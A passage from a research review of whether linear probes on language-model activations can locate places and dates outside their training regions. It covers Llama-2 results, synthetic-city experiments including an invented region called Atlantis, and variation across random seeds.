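Very large errors lower R² much more than they raise the proximity error. In the one-dimensional example, the predictions put the places in perfect order but had a negative R². Some of the disagreement could therefore disappear if both studies used the same measure. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report R² or errors in degrees for unseen countries, and Barenholtz doesn't report proximity errors for unseen continents.

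The measure can't explain everything, because a median longitude error of 150° is a failure by any standard. Whether the training data includes neighbours of the missing region probably matters more. A probe trained without Bolivia can still learn where South American activations belong from Peru, Brazil and Argentina, but a probe trained without the Americas has no training places from which to learn this.

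Dates allow a cleaner comparison, because a left-out period has training dates on either one side or both. Barenholtz split the historical figures into five blocks by year of death and left out one block at a time. When he left out deaths from 1600 to 1814, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years on a random split. Always guessing the average training date would have given an error of more than 300 years. When he left out deaths from 1815 to 2021, a block of similar length at the end of the timeline, the median error was 337 years. Interpolation also worked well in Gurnee and Tegmark's test, where leaving out one century raised Llama-2-70B's proximity error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

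Probes on language models can therefore predict dates in a gap between the periods they were trained on, but they do badly on dates past the end of the training range. Probes for location seem to follow the same pattern, but their accuracy drops more, even when the training data includes neighbouring regions.

Results for individual countries could connect the two geographic tests. Leaving out Australia is nearly the same as leaving out Oceania, while leaving out Belgium is almost pure interpolation. If the error in kilometres rose steadily with the distance to the nearest training place, that distance would explain the difference between the studies. Adding a few places from the missing region back into the training data would also be a useful test. If ten Australian towns were enough to locate the rest of Australia, the activations would already contain the country's internal layout, and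 only its position on the world map would be missing.

### What the results mean for labels, hierarchies and smooth codes

Separate country labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gurnee and Tegmark's probes place unseen countries better than such labels would allow.

The simplest smooth code, with one fixed direction for latitude and another for longitude, does not fit the results across continents well. A probe that learned those directions from Europe, Asia, Africa and Oceania should also work in the Americas, but for Llama-2-7B the longitude error there is about what one would expect from a probe with no usable information.

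A hierarchy of regions is consistent with both test results. Peru and Bolivia can share a feature for the Andes or for South America, so a probe trained on one can place the other. South America as a whole shares fewer features with the rest of the world, and some of them, such as the Spanish language, suggest the wrong continent. A wave code is also consistent with the results, because a wave is nearly straight over a short distance and bends over a long one. The published results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

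A model could have fixed directions for latitude and longitude alongside stronger country labels. Training fits a probe's weights to best predict the coordinates of the training places. If most of that prediction comes from the country labels, the probe may give the latitude direction too little weight to be useful in a new region. A probe's failure in a new region is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a success.

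To remove country information, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average activation. A new probe still put places within countries in roughly the right order, but he tested it on a random split. A better test would be to fit the probe on half of the countries and test it on the other half. This would show whether the direction in the activations that corresponds to "further north" in France is the same in India. The probe would work on the new countries if they shared that direction, but not if it relied on local region labels. Subtracting the averages requires each place's country but not its coordinates.

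### Invented cities

In a real language model, nobody knows what kind of map a successful probe should find. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on a world with a known map. This world contains 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, each named with a random number. The training text consists only of geometric statements, such as the distance between two cities or the compass direction from one to the other. The text never gives the cities' coordinates, and it has no languages, countries or familiar names from which a model could guess them.

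The models still learned a map. In those trained on all seven types of statement, the main principal components at layer 5 of 6 resembled the world even without a probe. Models trained on one type organised the cities quite differently from one another. For example, statements about distance produced thread-like shapes, while statements about angles produced a surface. A linear probe could decode the cities' coordinates from most of these models, so success on held-out cities is weak evidence about the shape of the underlying representation.

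Park then invented a region called Atlantis, with 100 cities in the Atlantic around 35° N, 35° W. He took the model already trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on statements that included these cities. He then trained a probe on 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The probe placed them fairly well when the fine-tuning statements were about angles and compass directions, but failed completely when the statements were about distances and perimeters. Across all the pairs of tasks Park tried, errors were nearly ten times larger when one of the tasks was distance.

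When Park included Atlantis in the model's original training, a probe trained without any Atlantis cities located them as accurately as any others, so the region's position in the middle of an ocean was not the cause. A linear probe can therefore work in a region it was not trained on if the model learned that region together with the rest of the map. However, this tests interpolation, since Atlantis lies between America, Europe and Africa.

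After fine-tuning on distances alone, the model could use the Atlantis cities in questions about distance but not in the other tasks. It had learned something about where the cities were, but apparently stored it in a part of the activations that doesn't encode the locations of other places. A probe might fail on a real country for the same reason, even if the language model can answer questions about that country.

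### Many training runs on the same map

Gurnee and Tegmark tested only one trained model of each Llama-2 size, so they can't show how much their results depend on chance during training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on a similar synthetic world. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data.

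Yang and Park fitted a probe on cities in the Americas and tested it on the rest of the world, then did the reverse. When a model had learned one joint map, the average R² was near or above 0. They also trained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models learned two separate maps, and R² fell far below 0. In their gallery of maps, they class the two parts as disjoint when the score is below −10.

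An R² near 0 is a good result here because Yang and Park measure error against the spread of cities within the tested region, whereas Barenholtz measures it against the spread of places across the whole world. On Yang and Park's scale, a probe that put every American city at the average position of the rest of the world would score roughly −20. Llama-2-7B's median errors for the Americas correspond to about the same score.

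With a joint map, a linear probe trained on one side of the Atlantic can therefore place cities on the other side much better than it does in Llama-2-7B, though still not precisely. An R² of 0 means the typical error is as large as the spread of cities in the region, so the probe finds only the right part of the world. Requiring accurate positions on a continent the probe wasn't trained on is too strict a test of whether a model has a map. But Llama-2-7B also fails the easier test of placing cities in the right part of the world, at least for the Americas.

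The two separate maps show one way such a failure can arise. When Yang and Park added the missing statements between the Americas and the rest of the world after the main training, the maps still didn't merge properly, and none of the 25 models trained this way passed their test of using the two groups together. This can't fully explain the failure in Llama-2, because ordinary text often connects America with other continents, though text that connects a small town in Ohio with one in Slovakia must be rare.

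Yang and Park also found that a probe's success across regions poorly predicts how well a model can use its map. They fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. They then tested it on combinations of cities from both groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models had ended their original training with nearly the same loss. The correlation between this accuracy and the probe's R² across regions was no stronger than 0.16.

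In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout training. This raised accuracy on the mixed combinations from 0.17 to 0.90, while adding shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. A model can make good use of a correct map, but a linear probe's score across regions doesn't show whether the model has one in a form it can use.

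Because results vary between seeds, small differences between real models may be due to chance. Llama-2-13B's error on unseen countries is 0.008 lower than Llama-2-70B's, and a different seed might reverse the order. Pythia's developers and other researchers have released ten training runs each of its 160-million and 410-million-parameter models, and the runs of each model differ only in their seeds. Yang and Park used these runs to test how models combine facts about invented people. Fitting coordinate probes to the same runs, with whole countries left out, would show how much the error varies between seeds.

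### Which earlier findings have been tested

Gurnee and Tegmark's and Barenholtz's tests cover only some of the patterns found with random splits.

| Finding on random splits | Tested on unseen regions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels off about halfway through the layers | No, these tests don't compare layers | Unknown |
| Larger Llama-2 models are more accurate | Yes, on countries, states and boroughs | Hardly any gain on countries and states, some on boroughs |
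| Llama-2 is more accurate than Pythia | Yes, on continents, with one model from each family | Small lead in R², with both models below 0 |
| One probe works for several kinds of place | No, only with all regions in the training data | Unknown |
| Asking for the location makes little difference, and random tokens lower accuracy | No | Unknown |

The comparison of families again can't separate family from size, because Llama-2-7B is also the larger model. Barenholtz didn't test the larger Llama-2 models, so the effect of size on the coordinates decoded for unseen continents is also unknown. Chu and colleagues withheld parts of Los Angeles and London from their fine-tuned models, but they used those areas to test written descriptions, not decoded coordinates.

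Of the missing results, accuracy on unseen regions at each layer would be the easiest to obtain. Barenholtz had already saved activations from ten layers, so repeating the continent test on them would only require new probes. The best layer for unseen regions could well differ from the best layer on a random split. If later layers mainly add information that identifies the country, accuracy on a random split would keep rising while accuracy on unseen regions levelled off earlier or fell.

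The effect of prompts also needs to be tested on countries the probe was not trained on. A prompt that asks about latitude and longitude makes little difference when the probe has already learned where each country is, but it could help in an unseen country if it led the model to represent position in the same way for all countries.

The most useful experiment on place type would remove a region's towns from the probe's training data but keep its lakes and landmarks. If keeping Lake Victoria and Kilimanjaro were enough for the probe to locate East African towns correctly, the map shared across place types would extend to a region whose towns the probe had never seen.
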